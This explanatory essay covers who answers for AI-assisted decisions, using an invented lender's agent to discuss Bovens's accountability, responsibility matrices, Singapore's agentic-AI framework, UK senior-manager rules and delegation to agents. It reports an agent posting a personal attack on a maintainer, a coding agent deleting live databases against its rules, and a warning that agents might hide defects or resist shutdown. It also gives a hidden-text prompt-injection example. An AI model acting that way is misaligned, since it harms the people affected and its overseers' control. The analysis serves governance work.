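# Who answers for AI decisions: delegation, human sign-off, and responsibility for failure, over-reliance and misuse

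## What accountability for an AI-assisted decision means

Accountability is the duty of a person or body to explain and justify conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies have long owed that duty for their staff's decisions. They now use artificial intelligence (AI) to score people, recommend outcomes and carry out steps of the work, so a decision that one official used to make may involve a software vendor, a data supplier, an engineering team and a clerk. Someone still has to answer for that decision, and political theory, moral philosophy and law all help to determine who, though much of that thinking predates these AI systems.

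In an invented example, a lender buys a scoring model from a vendor to estimate how likely each applicant is to repay. The lender also runs an AI agent, a system that carries out several steps and acts through other software. The agent fetches the applicant's credit report, reads the bank statements, runs the scoring model and writes a one-page summary with a recommendation. A loan officer reads the summary and signs the decision. The lender refuses a woman who has never missed a payment. The credit bureau had a default under her name, marked as a "possible" match. The agent entered the default in her file without the word "possible", her score fell below the lender's cut-off, and the officer signed the refusal.

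Accountability for the decision involves three separate questions: who should explain it to her, who could have stopped it, and who should compensate her for what she lost. The officer signed the file, but is not necessarily the answer to all three.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision, and the lender owes the applicant an explanation no matter who made the mistake. Who could have stopped the refusal is a question of responsibility, a word with two meanings that people often confuse. It can mean a task, such as the officer's task of checking files. It can also mean a part in causing an outcome, and the officer shares responsibility in this sense with whoever configured the agent's summaries and whoever decided that officers need not open the credit report. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty.

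*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes accountable parties, who step forward to answer, from liable parties, who step forward to compensate. These are often the same people, but not always, because under strict liability a court can make a company pay without proof that it did anything wrong. Payment can also end an inquiry too soon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) reports the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's worry that once a search for liability has found someone to pay, everyone else escapes responsibility.

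The same entry lists three conditions that most philosophical accounts set for responsibility for an outcome: the person helped to cause it, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. The officer meets the first. Whether she meets the other two depends on facts about her job, such as whether she could see the bureau's report and whether her targets left her time to read it.

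### Bovens's definition, applied to the refusal

Much of the AI literature borrows its definition of accountability from a 2007 study of the European Union's institutions, Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and narrowed it to a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Either can be a person or an organisation.

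| Element | In the refusal | How it can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The lender, or the manager who answers for its lending | The lender points to the vendor and the vendor points to the lender |
| Forum | An ombudsman, a regulator or a court that takes up the applicant's complaint | She has nowhere to take the complaint |
| Duty to explain and justify | The lender says which records and rules led to the refusal, and why it thought them good enough | The lender sends a form letter about "scoring criteria" |
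| Questions and judgement | The forum asks why a "possible" match counted as a default, and finds the refusal wrong | The forum receives a printout and nobody who can discuss it |
| Consequences | The lender has to reverse the refusal, compensate her or pay a fine | The forum can only file the complaint |

Scholars dispute whether the last row, consequences, belongs in the definition. Some would stop at reporting, debate and judgement. Bovens includes consequences because without them an actor is merely volunteering information, but he requires only that they be possible. He also avoids the word "sanction", since many ombudsmen get people redress without being able to punish anyone. Kun (2025), who uses bank lending as one of his examples in *Can AI be Accountable?*, holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. He also adds a later stage in which someone changes the AI system.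 Without that stage, the lender could apologise to this applicant and pay her, yet leave the agent to drop the word "possible" from the next file.

Transparency and control both fail Bovens's test, though they are often mistaken for accountability. A lender that publishes a description of its scoring model has given a forum useful material, but no forum has yet questioned the lender. When the lender sets a cut-off score, it controls the agent, but nobody has explained anything to anyone.

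An actor usually faces several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. He describes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums. He had public bodies in mind, so political forums have little direct power over a private lender, but the other kinds still apply. A court would ask whether the refusal was lawful, an auditor whether the lender followed its procedures, and a consumer group whether people like this applicant are refused too often, so an answer that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

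### Why the AI system cannot be the actor

The agent could generate a fluent explanation of the refusal on request, and the lender could pass it on. The explanation might even be accurate, but the agent has no obligation to give it and nothing to lose, as Bovens's actor does. Kun's wording varies on this point. He writes of AI that people cannot question or sanction, but he also describes a mechanism in which the forum puts its questions about the AI to "a responsible party", and only this second version works.

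Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *No One to Blame* that nobody can sue, fine or imprison an AI system. In their view, it also has no grasp of punishment and cannot learn from it as a person might. An engineering manager, one of the 27 AI professionals whose interviews they analysed, said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) raises the more practical difficulty of deciding which copy bears the legal duties when a company runs many copies of one model, and which system's duties survive when someone merges two.

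According to *Operational Agency* (2026), supporters of legal personhood for AI hope it would fill gaps in accountability and encourage responsible innovation. Critics answer that an AI system may have no assets to pay with beyond what its makers gave it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) would address this by requiring AI agents to carry registered capital or insurance, though it concedes that an agent under sanction could copy itself and acquire new credentials. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, the philosophers Floridi and Sanders would hold artificial agents accountable but not responsible, much as people correct a dog, and would modify or delete those that behave badly. Johnson objects that this draws attention away from the people who build and deploy the agents.

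In the refused applicant's case, Johnson's objection seems stronger. An insured agent might solve the problem of payment, but a person or company would still provide the money and decide to run the agent with those settings. Deleting the agent would give her no explanation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a tribunal rejected a simple form of the argument for holding an agent responsible, the airline's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

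Accountability is harder to establish when no company is visibly involved. Nguyen and colleagues describe an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, that wrote and published a personal attack on a maintainer of a well-known software library after the agent's proposed code was rejected. The agent had a human-seeming identity across several websites, and the maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took its side. For over a week nobody could identify the person operating it, so people could argue with the agent but had no one to hold accountable.

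### Provider, deployer and owner

In the terms of the EU's AI Act, the vendor is the provider, meaning the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a person, company, public authority or other body can hold either role, but the system itself cannot. If the lender had built its own scoring model and used it under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer. The law attaches different duties to each role.

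Neither term refers to a specific person at the lender. An organisation therefore also needs an owner, a named person who answers for one use of AI. At this lender, the owner might be the head of consumer lending. The owner's responsibilities include the AI agent, which holds none of these roles itself.

### Three positions a person can hold

A person can approve each decision before it takes effect, as the loan officer does at the lender. Engineers call this being "in the loop". A person can also watch the system run and step in when something looks wrong, which engineers call being "on the loop". The lender's supervisor does this with a live view of the day's refusals and a button to halt the agent. Or a person can set the rules in advance and leave the system to apply them, as the credit manager did by fixing the cut-off score.

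The questions a forum can fairly ask someone depend on that person's position. The officer can explain this refusal, and the supervisor can explain why she let a run of odd refusals go by. The credit manager may never have heard of the applicant, but he can explain why the lender treats an unconfirmed default as a default. His position is easy to overlook, and automation tends to make it more important. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, responsibility in public offices that issue student loans, tax returns or speeding tickets by computer has moved from the officials who met the citizen to the managers and computer experts who turn policy into program rules.

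With an AI agent, one decision can involve more than one of these positions. Blycha and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that selects and takes actions "without a human approving each action". The officer approved the refusal, but nobody approved the step in which the agent copied the default and dropped the word "possible". The only human control over that step was whatever rules someone had written beforehand.

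Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this kind of loss "qualification attrition". Caveats and uncertainties are dropped as an analysis passes from one stage to the next, until the person who authorises the result no longer has the grounds to do so. This can happen even if each contributor does competent work, though Hill's account is theoretical and does not establish how often it does. Hill also separates authority, which is permission to commit the organisation, from accountability, which is the obligation to give an account afterwards. A person can have one without the other. Nguyen and colleagues use "nominal responsibility" for the case where a person formally answers for a system but has no power to intervene in it. An officer whose system accepted only approvals would be in that position.

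### Four barriers to accountability

Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in 1996, when most software followed rules that programmers had written. In 2022, Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues re-examined these barriers for systems that learn from data.

The best-known obstacle to accountability is the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a system, it is hard to say whose contribution did the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia's classic case is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the investigators found it hard to blame any one person. Cooper and colleagues point out that machine learning involves even more people, because developers build on models that other companies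 trained for general purposes.

Bovens lists four ways for a forum to decide whom to hold to account. It can hold the organisation responsible, start with the person at the top and work down the chain of command, treat every member as answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. He considers the last the fairest. Courts and regulators often prefer to hold the organisation responsible, which doesn't require them to identify individuals. This also suits the refused applicant, because the lender cannot then shift the blame to its staff.

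The barrier of bugs is the habit of treating software errors as a natural hazard for which nobody is to blame. Statistical models make this excuse more plausible because they all get some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that is 94% accurate. Its makers can call each missed tumour an expected error, although people chose to release a detector with that error rate.

A company can also blame the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helps cause the harm but intends nothing. Cooper and colleagues note that a company can switch between two excuses. If a loan applicant complains about her own case, the lender says the model is performing within its promised error rate. If she replies that an average doesn't answer her complaint, the lender says her case was a bug.

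Ownership without liability describes companies that claim full property rights in their software but disclaim liability for the harm it does. Owner here means the company that holds those rights, not a named person inside the lender. The vendor might refuse an outside audit on grounds of trade secrecy while its licence excludes all damages. Cooper and colleagues add a newer variation, "the human user as scapegoat", citing accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving feature. A vendor whose interface hides the credit report could blame the officer for not reading it.

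Cooper and colleagues think people can weaken these barriers with standards of care and audits at each stage of development, and with strict liability for those best placed to prevent harm. Their evidence is the field of algorithmic fairness, where researchers could have dismissed discrimination as a bug but chose to work on it. Nguyen and colleagues object that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable however hard anyone tries, and they found 17 of their 20 conditions for this in the OpenClaw case. But they also accept that accountability can become possible once the arrangement changes, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. An anonymous operator of a free tool may have no reason to change the arrangement, but the lender can change its own, because it chose its vendor, its agent and its officers' workload.

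### System failure, over-reliance and misuse

A decision can go wrong in three ways that call for different explanations from different people. In a system failure, the AI system produces a wrong output in ordinary use, as the agent did when it reported a possible default as a definite one. Over-reliance means trusting an AI system more than its accuracy warrants, without intending harm. It would have occurred if the summary had shown two different dates of birth and the officer had signed anyway because the tool had been right all week. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. Misuse means using or manipulating the system for a harmful or forbidden purpose, as when a loan broker hides a line of white text in a client's bank statement to instruct the agent to recommend approval.

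One loan can involve more than one of failure, over-reliance and misuse. The agent failed in the original refusal, and the officer may have over-relied on it. If the summaries had been accurate in nearly every earlier check and she could not see the bureau's report, her trust was reasonable, and whoever designed her job should answer the questions about the refusal.

Other writers use the word "misuse" differently. The AI Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers any use outside the provider's intended purpose that might result from ordinary human behaviour. A lender that ran a consumer-loan model on small businesses could fall under it even without bad intent.

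Research on automation uses "misuse" in a sense even further from the everyday one. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used it to mean over-reliance, "disuse" to mean neglecting automation that would help, and "abuse" to mean managers and designers automating without regard for the effect on human performance. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, kept that usage, and Hill still refers to the distinction as familiar in 2026. In that vocabulary, the officer who signs too quickly is misusing the tool, but there is no term for the broker's trick.

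## Naming who answers for what inside an organisation

At the lender, an officer signed the refusal, a supervisor watched the day's decisions and a credit manager had set the cut-off score. Nobody had decided whether the agent could leave the word "possible" out of a summary. An organisation can find gaps like this before they hurt anyone if it writes down which decisions its AI systems affect and which person answers for each.

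### From a list of decisions to a list of names

The lender starts by listing its decisions. It runs only two systems, a scoring model and an agent, but its staff had to decide which model to buy, which records the agent fetches, how closely a name must match before a record enters the file, what the summary keeps, where to set the cut-off, and whether each applicant gets a loan. Only the last of these decisions produces a signature. Staff make the others once, often while setting up software, and those decisions then affect every file. A list of only the signed decisions would miss most of what went wrong for the refused applicant.

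Each decision then needs an owner. The lender should write down a person, or a post that one person holds, rather than "the lending department", because an individual has to attend if there is a hearing. It should also name a deputy and set a date to review the entry. One person can own many decisions without doing the work involved. The head of consumer lending, for example, will probably never write an instruction for the agent.

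For every system, the lender also assigns four tasks: designing it, approving it for use, monitoring it and stopping it. Engineers design the agent's summaries, so someone else should approve them. Monitoring means that a particular person looks at results on a schedule, for instance at the share of refusals that rest on a single record. Stopping is easy to forget, because nobody plans a launch around it. (What the agent may do without asking is a question of permissions, which the lender settles separately.)

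The lender then records who may overrule whom. The officer may reject the agent's recommendation, but the lender must also decide whether the supervisor can reverse the officer. If the supervisor halts the agent on a busy morning, the head of consumer lending may be allowed to restart it alone or may need the risk team's agreement. Risk staff who think a model is not ready may be able to block the launch or only to write a memo. These questions are much easier to settle in advance, when nobody knows whom the answers will favour.

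A map of this kind goes out of date quickly as the vendor updates its model, the credit bureau changes its report format, or an owner leaves. After each such change, someone should review the entries it affects.

### The responsibility matrix

Project managers have a standard form for such a record, the responsibility matrix, often called RACI after the words responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. For each task, it shows who does the work, who answers for it, whom they must consult beforehand and whom they tell afterwards. "Responsible" here means only doing the work. Several people can share the work, but the usual rule allows only one accountable person per task.

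The lender's first attempt might look like this.

| Decision or task | Does the work | Answers for it | Consulted beforehand | Told afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the scoring model | Credit analysts | Head of consumer lending | Risk team, compliance | Loan officers |
| Setting the cut-off score | Credit manager | Head of consumer lending; chief risk officer | Finance | Loan officers |
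| Deciding what the agent's summary keeps | Engineers | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Approving or refusing one loan | Loan officer | Head of consumer lending | Nobody, in routine cases | The applicant |
| Watching the day's refusals | Supervisor | Head of consumer lending | Risk team | Credit manager |
| Stopping the agent | Supervisor | Head of consumer lending; head of technology | Nobody, in an emergency | Risk team, loan officers |

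The head of consumer lending and the head of technology both answer for stopping the agent, so each may wait for the other to act. Suppose the supervisor notices on a Friday afternoon that refusals are running at twice the usual rate. She isn't sure anything is wrong, so she asks them. The head of consumer lending waits for the technology department to say whether the agent has a fault, while the head of technology waits for the lending department to say whether the refusals are mistaken. Both act sensibly given how they understand their jobs, but the agent goes on refusing people all weekend. The lender could fix this row of the table by letting the supervisor stop the agent on her own judgement, making the head of consumer lending alone answer for the stop and the restart, and moving the head of technology to the "consulted" column.

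The row with no owner explains the refused applicant's case. The engineers were asked for a one-page summary and treated it as a layout task. The lending staff assumed that the agent copied records in full. So the engineers decided which evidence to include without realising it, and nobody who understood credit records reviewed that decision. Once the head of consumer lending answers for that row, she has a reason to ask what the summary leaves out.

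In the row for approving or refusing one loan, the loan officer is listed as doing the work but not as answering for it. This may surprise anyone who thinks that signing a decision means accepting accountability for it. Whether she belongs in the next column depends on what she can see and what she can refuse.

### Three lines of staff

Many banks and other large organisations also divide their staff into three groups by how close they are to the decision, an arrangement the Institute of Internal Auditors calls the Three Lines Model. Operating staff take and manage risks in their work. Risk and compliance staff set standards, and test and challenge what the operating staff do. Internal auditors examine both groups and report to the board, so that the managers whose work they inspect cannot suppress the findings.

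At the lender, the operating staff include the officer, the supervisor, the engineers and the head of consumer lending. Risk staff would test the scoring model before launch and ask how often the bureau's "possible" matches turn out to belong to someone else. An internal auditor might compare the agent's summaries in fifty refused files with the original credit reports. This would reveal the missing word even if everyone earlier in the process had overlooked it, though perhaps months after the first wrong refusals.

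The model also shows a problem in the cut-off row, where the chief risk officer shares accountability with the head of consumer lending. She cannot credibly challenge a cut-off she is accountable for, so she should move to the "consulted" column. If the lender wants her to have the power to block a cut-off, it has to record that power separately, because the matrix has no column for a veto.

Adding reviewers can make each one less careful. The officer may sign more readily because risk staff tested the model, while the risk staff may pass the model because an officer will look at every file. Each group needs to know what the others check. In the refused applicant's case, neither testing the model nor reading the summary would have involved opening the bureau's report.

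### Singapore's allocation for AI agents

Governments have begun to publish such allocations of responsibility for AI agents. Singapore launched one at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement from its digital ministry (MDDI), describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, has since revised it using comments from more than 60 companies. The revised version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, 2026), dates from May and was updated in June. It is guidance, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty under the framework itself.

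IMDA starts from the position that organisations and people stay accountable for what their agents decide and do. It then offers an illustrative split of duties among four groups:

- Leaders, such as board members, executives and department heads, set the goals for using agents. They decide which uses to permit, including limits on the data an agent can reach, and choose the approach to risk and to escalating problems.
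- Product teams, including designers and engineers, turn those goals into requirements. They build and test the agent, monitor it after launch and teach people to use it responsibly.
- Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and secure templates, and regularly attack the system themselves to find its weaknesses.
- Users follow the usage policies, attend training and report faults promptly.

IMDA's division of duties among four groups would have helped the lender, because it explicitly makes the team that built the agent responsible for monitoring it after launch. It would not have settled who answers for the summary, because what an agent must keep from a credit report is partly a business rule, which belongs to leaders, and partly a design requirement, which belongs to the product team. The list assigns duties to groups, and no single person in it answers for one use of an agent from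 start to finish. Risk staff and internal auditors are not listed separately. Users' duties are mostly to behave well. IMDA recommends elsewhere in the framework that people approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, but the list of users' duties does not include the power to refuse an agent's output.

PwC Singapore's arrangement, which IMDA published as a case study, comes closer to naming a person. The firm's technology unit, the AI Factory, built a system that drafts research and analysis sections for internal reports. A user chooses the sections, and three agents, working mostly in sequence, retrieve source material and write a draft using PwC's standard templates. PwC divided the duties as follows.

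| Role at PwC Singapore | What it covers | Nearest equivalent at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Use case owner | Confirms that the use is appropriate, answers for responsible use and makes sure human oversight is in place | Head of consumer lending |
| Technology risk team | Helps to assess risks and advises on controls, access rights and data sources | Risk team |
| AI Factory | Designs, builds and maintains the system, monitors for model changes and manages updates | Engineers |
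| End users and subject specialists | Check drafts for accuracy and completeness, correct them and approve them before use | Loan officer |

The use case owner is missing from IMDA's general list. PwC also made the AI Factory responsible for handling changes to the underlying model, so that users don't discover a change by noticing odd drafts. At the lender, that duty would apply when the vendor updates the scoring model and the old cut-off no longer works as the credit manager intended.

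The comparison with lending is limited because PwC's reviewers are told to treat each text as a first draft, and a specialist who dislikes a paragraph can rewrite it from the sources. A loan officer gets a finished recommendation on a person she may never meet, and may not have access to the record behind it. PwC's account is also self-reported, and it describes who does what but not how many errors the reviewers caught. Neither IMDA's list nor PwC's assigns anyone the power to switch the system off, so a lender copying either one would still have to decide who holds that power.

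### Rules that require a named person

UK law requires financial firms to name the people responsible for regulated activities. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, these people must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their areas. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and larger firms must also keep a map of who manages what, similar to the lender's matrix. The regime covers only the top of a firm, so the head of consumer lending could be the agent's owner in the lender's records while a director above her carries the legal duty.

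No senior manager role exists for AI, so firms have to fit AI into the roles they already have. GLACIS (2026), a vendor's compliance guide, suggests considering the chief executive for AI strategy, the chief risk officer for AI risk and the heads of business lines for the effect on customers. That is a sensible reading of the regime, but it puts one lending agent under at least three senior managers. Unless they agree where each one's responsibility ends, the lender will have the Friday afternoon problem again at board level.

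The regime changed in 2026, mainly to reduce paperwork. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises firms' conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, published new rules in April. According to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026), the rules cover statements of responsibilities and responsibilities maps, among other things, and most took effect on 24 April. The PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) explains that deeper changes have to wait for legislation.

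Guidance on AI has come separately. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that a parliamentary committee concluded that the two regulators were doing too little about AI risks, and asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 what level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI harms consumers. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October. Governance and accountability is one of their three main subjects, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. In late November the FCA published expectations for AI agents, addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026)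 reports that the FCA reminded firms that they and their senior managers keep their regulatory obligations when they use agents.

Rundle's complaint matters because a senior manager's responsibility for a breach in her area depends on whether she took "reasonable steps". The regulator asks whether she did what someone in her post could reasonably have done, and that standard is still unsettled for AI agents. The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA published in 2026, judged the regime broadly robust where AI supports human decisions. But it also found, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026), that more autonomous and opaque systems could make it harder to identify who is responsible and to keep meaningful human control.

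A case from before the current wave of AI agents suggests how a regulator might judge whether a manager took reasonable steps. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly managed its arrangement with the company running the platform, including getting enough assurance that the company was ready. A senior manager at the lender might face similar questions if they accepted the vendor's word about the scoring model.

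The United States and Australia have rules for their own government agencies, which do not bind a private lender. An April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget requires each federal agency to have a chief AI officer and sets minimum safeguards, such as testing before launch and human oversight, for "high-impact" uses. The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular use only with a written justification. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. Australia's policy on government use of AI requires agencies to name officials accountable for carrying it out. The policy's second version, which took effect in December 2025, added a requirement for an accountable owner for each use of AI within its scope.

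These regimes make named people responsible for different things. The UK names a person for an area of business, whatever technology it uses. The US memorandum names one official for all of an agency's AI, so outsiders know whom to contact first, but that official is far removed from any single decision. Australia's rule for individual uses is closest to the ownership this lender needs. For the refused applicant, though, the UK approach has an advantage that neither government policy offers, because a regulator outside the organisation can fine the named person.

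### When the owner cannot act

Naming an owner takes little effort, but critics of the practice point out that the person named may lack the authority, information or time to do anything. Nguyen and colleagues call this nominal responsibility.

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where workers must answer for decisions they have little power to change. They interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces, including five bankers and loan officers whose employers used automated underwriting. The software approved or refused the loan, and the worker explained the outcome to the customer. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one banker said. A loan officer recalled two customers in very similar positions. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only apologise to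 the customer it refused. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed a natural disaster or a medical insurance problem. They thought these customers deserved different treatment, but the software gave them little means of recording the circumstances or changing the result.

The interviews covered only five finance workers, too few to show how common this is, and they record only the workers' side. They also concern answering to customers in person, which is different from being formally named as an owner in a responsibility matrix. But they do show how an employer can make junior staff answer for a system without anyone deciding that they should.

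Permission to refuse may not be enough either. A recruiting director in the same study could depart from the AI system's recommendation but had to defend doing so to colleagues, whereas following it needed no defence.

Naming someone more senior gives responsibility to a person who has the authority to act but may lack the information to judge individual decisions. The head of consumer lending can change the cut-off or stop the agent, but she never sees the bureau reports. Hill calls this a "formation-authorisation gap", the difference between the grounds a decision needs and the grounds that the person authorising it can reach, understand and challenge. Some in the industry therefore object that senior managers should not have to answer for systems they do not fully understand. According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA's position is that it is reasonable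 to expect them to understand those systems.

Hill's theory suggests that the person who authorises a model's use needs to know its test results, known limits and uncertainties. If that information reaches them, even an opaque model can leave only a small gap, whereas a fully explainable model can leave a large one if it doesn't. By that standard, the head of consumer lending needs to know that some defaults in the files are unconfirmed and roughly how many of those belong to other people, but she does not need to follow the scoring model's arithmetic.

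The better answer to the objection is to match accountability to real power. A person should answer for a decision only if she can refuse it or stop the system without asking permission, and has enough information and time to know when she should. The lender can test this by asking the supervisor to halt the agent on a normal working day, then checking whether the button works and whether anyone reprimands her. It could also let an officer open the bureau's report, return a file and note a medical bankruptcy, and then count how many files she can handle in a day at that pace. If the lender will not give someone those powers, it should not list her as answering for the outcome. Lee and colleagues say organisations should ask such questions before launch: where the AI system sits in the chain of decisions, who will be accountable for its output, and what the workers there will need.

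If accountability follows power, a manager can try to escape it by arranging to have no power or by staying uninformed. The lender can prevent this by holding whoever withheld the power accountable instead of the person who lacked it. If a manager sets a target of 80 files a day, leaving officers no time to open credit reports, the manager answers for the unopened reports. UK law already tends to support this approach, because a senior manager who gives a task to someone without the means to do it will struggle to show that she took reasonable steps.

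There is little evidence that naming owners leads to better decisions. Abarca's fine shows that a named owner can face consequences, but it came five years after the customers lost access to their accounts. A 2024 FCA survey cited by GLACIS found that 84% of firms had an accountable individual for their approach to AI. It measured how common the practice was, not whether those firms made fewer mistakes. Most firms also reported three or more accountable people or bodies, so many may have the lender's problem of two managers each waiting for the other.

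## Delegating authority to AI agents

A loan officer who skips a check knows she may miss a promotion or lose her job, which affects how carefully she works. An AI agent has no job to lose. When people delegate work to an agent, they give it a task, some authority and some access, but the people and organisations around it remain accountable.

An agent's task is the work it is given, such as assembling a loan file. Its authority is permission to take certain steps, such as requesting a credit report. Its access is whatever its passwords, keys and software connections make technically possible, which can be much more than it has permission to do. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, the agent broke its safety rules by using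 a digital key with too many permissions.

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) regards engineers changing an agent's settings after it causes harm as a repair, not as accountability. He partly agrees with the objection that nobody holds an autopilot accountable either and that the liability of the companies involved is enough, but points out that liability affects an agent's actions only through the limits its operators set in advance. He also considers giving future agents a stake in their own survival, and warns that such agents might hide defects or resist shutdown. Whoever delegates authority to an agent therefore has to do most of their work before it starts.

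### One loan file and two agents

A self-employed plumber applies to the lender for a £12,000 loan, and the loan officer asks the lender's agent to assemble the plumber's file. Because his income varies from month to month, the agent asks a second agent, run by another company, to calculate his average income from a year of bank statements, which is an example of sub-delegation. The second agent returns a figure of £3,400 a month. The lender's agent puts this figure in the summary, runs the scoring model and recommends approval.

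| | Officer to lending agent | Lending agent to income agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Assemble the file and recommend an outcome | Work out average monthly income |
| Authority | Request this applicant's records and run the scoring model | Read and add up his statements |
| Access | Credit bureau, bank statements, scoring model | Twelve months of statements, with no power to change them |
| What stays with people | The head of consumer lending answers for this use of AI | The lender still answers to the applicant, and the other company answers to the lender under their contract |

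The table shows a well-run hand-off. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes what can go wrong. The first agent may pass on only part of the task, and the second may then use a credential that identifies the software but not the person it is working for. For instance, the lending agent might not tell the income agent that the plumber moves money between his own accounts, so the income agent counts the transfers as earnings. Information can also be lost when the second agent reports back. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) found that when a strong model delegated reading to a weaker one, the weaker model's summary often left out signs that a document had no known source.

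### Which tasks to hand over

The most detailed proposal for deciding what to delegate comes from three researchers at Google DeepMind. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, list eleven features of a task that bear on the decision, including its cost, its duration and how much sensitive background it requires. Three of them matter most for a lender:

- Criticality is how important the task is and how serious a failure would be.
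- Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the effects.
- Verifiability is how easily and cheaply someone can check the result.

A draft summary is easy to reverse until someone acts on it. A loan refusal is harder to reverse, because even if the lender changes its mind, the plumber may already have lost the van he wanted to buy. Some features of a task can also favor delegating it while others weigh against it. Anyone can check the plumber's income by adding up the same statements, but the lender needs years to find out whether he was a good risk, and it never finds out if it refuses him.

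Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating a task only if there is a precise way to check the outcome. If a task is too subjective to check, or checking it would take too many resources, the system should keep dividing it until each piece can be checked, which they call "contract-first decomposition". The lender could therefore delegate "add up the deposits, leaving out transfers between his own accounts", but not "assess his finances". This works well for sums and record searches, but less well for questions such as whether one large customer makes the plumber's income unsafe, because dividing the question doesn't remove the need for judgement. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that very small, safe tasks don't justify the effort.

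Their framework is only a proposal, but some companies already sort tasks in a similar way. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA published, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, mostly password resets and similar jobs, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports savings on software licences but no error rates, and its results may not apply to decisions such as loan refusals, where a mistake does more damage than a failed password reset.

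The lender also needs a record of what it has delegated. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes a delegation register listing each task a team has handed to AI, how much autonomy the AI has, the reason, and its results so far. It also requires a named human owner for every output. The responsibility matrix already shows who answers for a decision, so the register mainly adds the evidence for trusting the agent with that decision. Under *HAIF*, an agent gains autonomy only after at least three, five or eight work cycles, depending on the level, and any team member can reduce it without asking permission.

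Bara's rules would not allow this lender's agent to write the whole recommendation, as it does now. For a task with serious consequences that is only moderately structured and moderately easy to check, they allow an agent with an established record to assist a person, but not to produce the output for her to review. Bara describes his thresholds as reasoned estimates and has not tested the framework in the field. He leaves out chains of agents because he thinks they would blur a natural person's accountability, so the lender would have to add its own entry for the income agent, including who may approve a change of supplier.

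### Span of control and the zone of indifference

Management researchers use "span of control" for the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI, asking how many agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptable error rate. They give no number because it depends on the stakes and on how reliable the agents are. A supervisor who can follow the work of eight loan officers may not be able to follow eight agents, which may finish files faster than she can review them. If those agents call on others, she may not know how many she is supervising.

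They also borrow the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. For current AI systems, they say, this covers almost any request that does not trigger a safety filter or break a system instruction. This is dangerous in a long chain of agents, because each one can pass on a slightly wrong instruction without noticing.

Suppose the credit manager asks for one-page summaries. To save space, the lending agent instructs the income agent to return a single figure. The income agent returns £3,400 without mentioning that two months of statements were missing. No filter stops either instruction because both look harmless, but the officer now sees a figure that looks firm and is based on incomplete evidence.

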